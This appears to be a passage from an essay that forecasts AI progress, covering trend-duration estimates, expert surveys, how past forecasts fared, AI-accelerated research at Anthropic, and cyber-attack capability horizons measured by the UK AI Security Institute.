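With a = 7 and t = 2, this is 1 - 7/9, or 22%. The median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite because the formula allows for extremely long trends. Alexander describes seven years as the average. To get that average from the same family of distributions (Pareto), we have to square the fraction, which raises the chance of the trend ending within two years to 1 - (7/9)², or 40%.

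The result also depends on when the trend began. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries that led to today's models, and several of them would make reasonable starting points.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
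| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 33% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

These dates belong to different trends. The trend of doubling about every four months is only two years old, so by this rule it has an even chance of changing by 2028. The older trend of doubling every seven months has a better chance of lasting. A forecaster could expect the horizon to keep growing but give considerable weight to a return to the slower rate. The rule covers any change in the trend, so the change could also be another acceleration, like the one in 2024.

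The assumption that we are asking at a random moment in the trend is doubtful, because interest in AI has grown with its capabilities. If the number of people asking how long the trend would last doubled every year until it ended, about three-quarters of them would ask in its last two years.

We also know that growth in training spending drives part of this trend. Raffel cites leaked documents that suggest OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. If that spending grew fivefold each year for seven more years, it would reach about $780 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Spending growth will have to slow much sooner than Lindy's Law suggests, and progress could last another seven years only if gains in efficiency replaced that growth.

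Alexander accepts that a model of the causes would be better, and cites the AI Futures timelines model as work sceptics should know. He says forecasters who study the causes think developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, and are unsure whether AI-assisted research could speed up progress after that. In such a model, progress slows when something it depends on, such as money or chips, grows more slowly. For example, Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that progress would continue at about 62% of its former pace if investment stopped growing. A doubling time of four months would become 6.5 months, and reaching the month-long horizon would take 22 months instead of 14. AI could cancel that delay if it sped up research enough.

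Alexander mainly criticises the habit of expecting a trend to bend just when somebody analyses it. He cites United Nations forecasts that repeatedly predicted falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasts that repeatedly predicted the same for new solar power. These examples show that the mistake is common, but he chose them because the forecasts failed. His own example of airspeed records shows that some trends do stop.

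### Slow and fast forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

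The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Including it gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the overall median falls between those years. This estimate is approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

Experts in the survey also forecast METR's horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months. Growing from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, so if that took until the end of 2030, each doubling would take more than three years. Either many experts expected a severe slowdown soon after 2026, or they had not worked out what their first answer implied for the second.

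Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) is pessimistic in a different way. He expected models to keep improving, but in ways that would "decouple" from general intelligence. Reinforcement learning would make them reliable at tasks with easily checked answers, but they would fail at other tasks. On this view, the time horizon could keep doubling without bringing AGI much closer.

METR's new tasks provide some support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But results from a single date can't show whether the models' judgment has stopped improving or is still improving from a lower level. METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to find out.

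Data from inside companies also fit Ruthenis's view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company figures to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold adjustment would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold.

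A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the horizon on real work will take longer to double than METR's, and the delay will grow with every doubling. However, staff may give models harder work as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate.

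The strongest evidence for faster progress comes from inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 the company's models have improved on its version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but considers that figure very uncertain.

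METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the argument properly. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

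These results are compatible with the steady trend in the public ECI, because the fastest gains were in models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz goes much further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a "naive extrapolation" puts AI systems that can improve themselves without human help less than a year away. Such self-improvement requires judgment as well as code, and models were weakest at judgment in METR's new tasks.

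### How forecasts of slower progress fared

In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. She withdrew the forecast a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, after Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if it could be measured.

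Faisal reports a horizon of about a work week, which is already at the top of her original range. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon in early September, a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the trend at about 85 hours by the end of December. Her first forecast was probably too low, but her second may be slightly too high.

Cotra also gives a reason why the horizon might grow faster than exponentially. A one-hour task is hard to divide between several people, but a month-long project usually splits into parts. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing up the work. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. METR tries to exclude tasks that people can easily split. By her argument, the step from 16 hours to 167 may still be easier than the step from 1.5 hours to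 16, although both are about tenfold.

Other forecasts of slower progress have done badly as well:

- The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an 80% horizon of about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's result of 3.1 hours came out on 8 May, before the survey had closed.
- In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).
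- Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's best estimate for Anthropic's overall acceleration was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3.
- *METR Time Horizons* used the argument about reinforcement learning budgets to predict slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The reported doubling time was still 3.6 months in November 2026, so that forecast now depends on 2027.

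The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted also levelled off far too low, though they did not offer it as a forecast.

Ruthenis's record is mixed. He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. Instead, GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI, gaining in about six months what would take almost a year at the recent rate. But he was mainly predicting the effect of larger pre-training runs, whereas GPT-5 also used reasoning, and he had warned that benchmark gains might mean little. He also wrote that his predictions might fail if AI "solved" mathematics. That has not happened, but Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years.

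Forecasts of faster progress have also been wrong. According to Naam, the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario had models completing months-long tasks by late 2026, on a scale like METR's. A work week is well short of that. Yet Mowshowitz says METR's estimate of research acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario. The scenario was too fast on one measure and too slow on the other, so its accuracy is better judged separately on each.

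These examples show that forecasts of a slowdown have recently been a poor reason to delay preparations. They don't measure how often such forecasts fail, because surprises attract more attention than ordinary results.

### Forecasting each capability separately

If developers have to fund gains in each skill separately, a general index is a poor guide to any particular skill. Suppose an index averages ten skills, and cyber-attack skill rises by 10 points a year while the other nine fall by 1.1 points each. The index stays almost flat, so someone who uses it as a warning sign misses a rapid increase in danger. This can happen even if the trade-offs are avoidable, because a developer may prefer to spend its budget on the skill that sells best.

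METR expects that time horizons already range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If one skill has a horizon a thousand times shorter than another, it is about ten doublings behind. That is about 40 months if both horizons double every four months, and longer if the weaker skill improves more slowly.

Forecasts also depend on the reliability required. For the end of 2026, Redwood Research forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days on the same kind of task. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only 50% reliability, while a hospital needs 90%, so a model could be dangerous before a hospital can rely on it.

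A forecast for one capability should therefore take into account measurements of that capability and what developers are likely to train next. But there is less data on any single capability, and the general factor is strong enough that the ECI is still informative about most of them. A sensible forecaster would start with the general trend and adjust it for each capability's record.

### Cyber attacks compared with the general index

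Cyber-attack skill is a good test, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it separately. AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and estimates the length of task they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

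At about five ECI points per doubling, the ECI's recent trend corresponds to one doubling every 4.3 months, close to AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months. Naam uses the same five-point rule of thumb for horizons at 80% success. Until February, cyber skill was rising about as fast as general capability, with no sign that one was growing at the other's expense.

The two newer models may have broken that pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at AISI's first estimate of the doubling time and 23 months at its second. By May 2026, eight months later, Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six tasks longer than eight hours. Record ECI scores rose at their usual rate over this period. METR's software trend also changed little. AISI's estimate of that trend's doubling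 time fell from 4.2 months to 4 when AISI included Mythos Preview.

This is weak evidence that cyber skill has pulled ahead of general capability. AISI says it is unclear whether the jump starts a faster trend. Its longest task takes 12 hours and the best models solve almost all of its tasks, so the true horizon could be far longer than the tests can measure. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

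In longer tests without that limit, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show how the model would do against networks that have them. But an official who waited for the ECI to accelerate before preparing for such attacks would have started too late.

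### Adoption after capability stops

AI's effects would keep growing even if its capabilities stopped improving, because companies take years to change their software, train staff and decide which work to hand over. If 20% of firms use a technology today and the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year, the share rises to 33% after one year, 50% after two and 80% after four, even though the technology has not changed. A forecast of AI's effect on jobs therefore needs an assumption about adoption as well as one about capability.

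People can also get more out of an unchanged model by improving the tools around it, called a harness. Raffel cites reports that recent open models with a good harness are nearly as useful for coding as the best closed models of late 2025, and can run on ordinary home computers. He also cites a recently developed AI worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. It apparently combines a mediocre model with a sophisticated harness.
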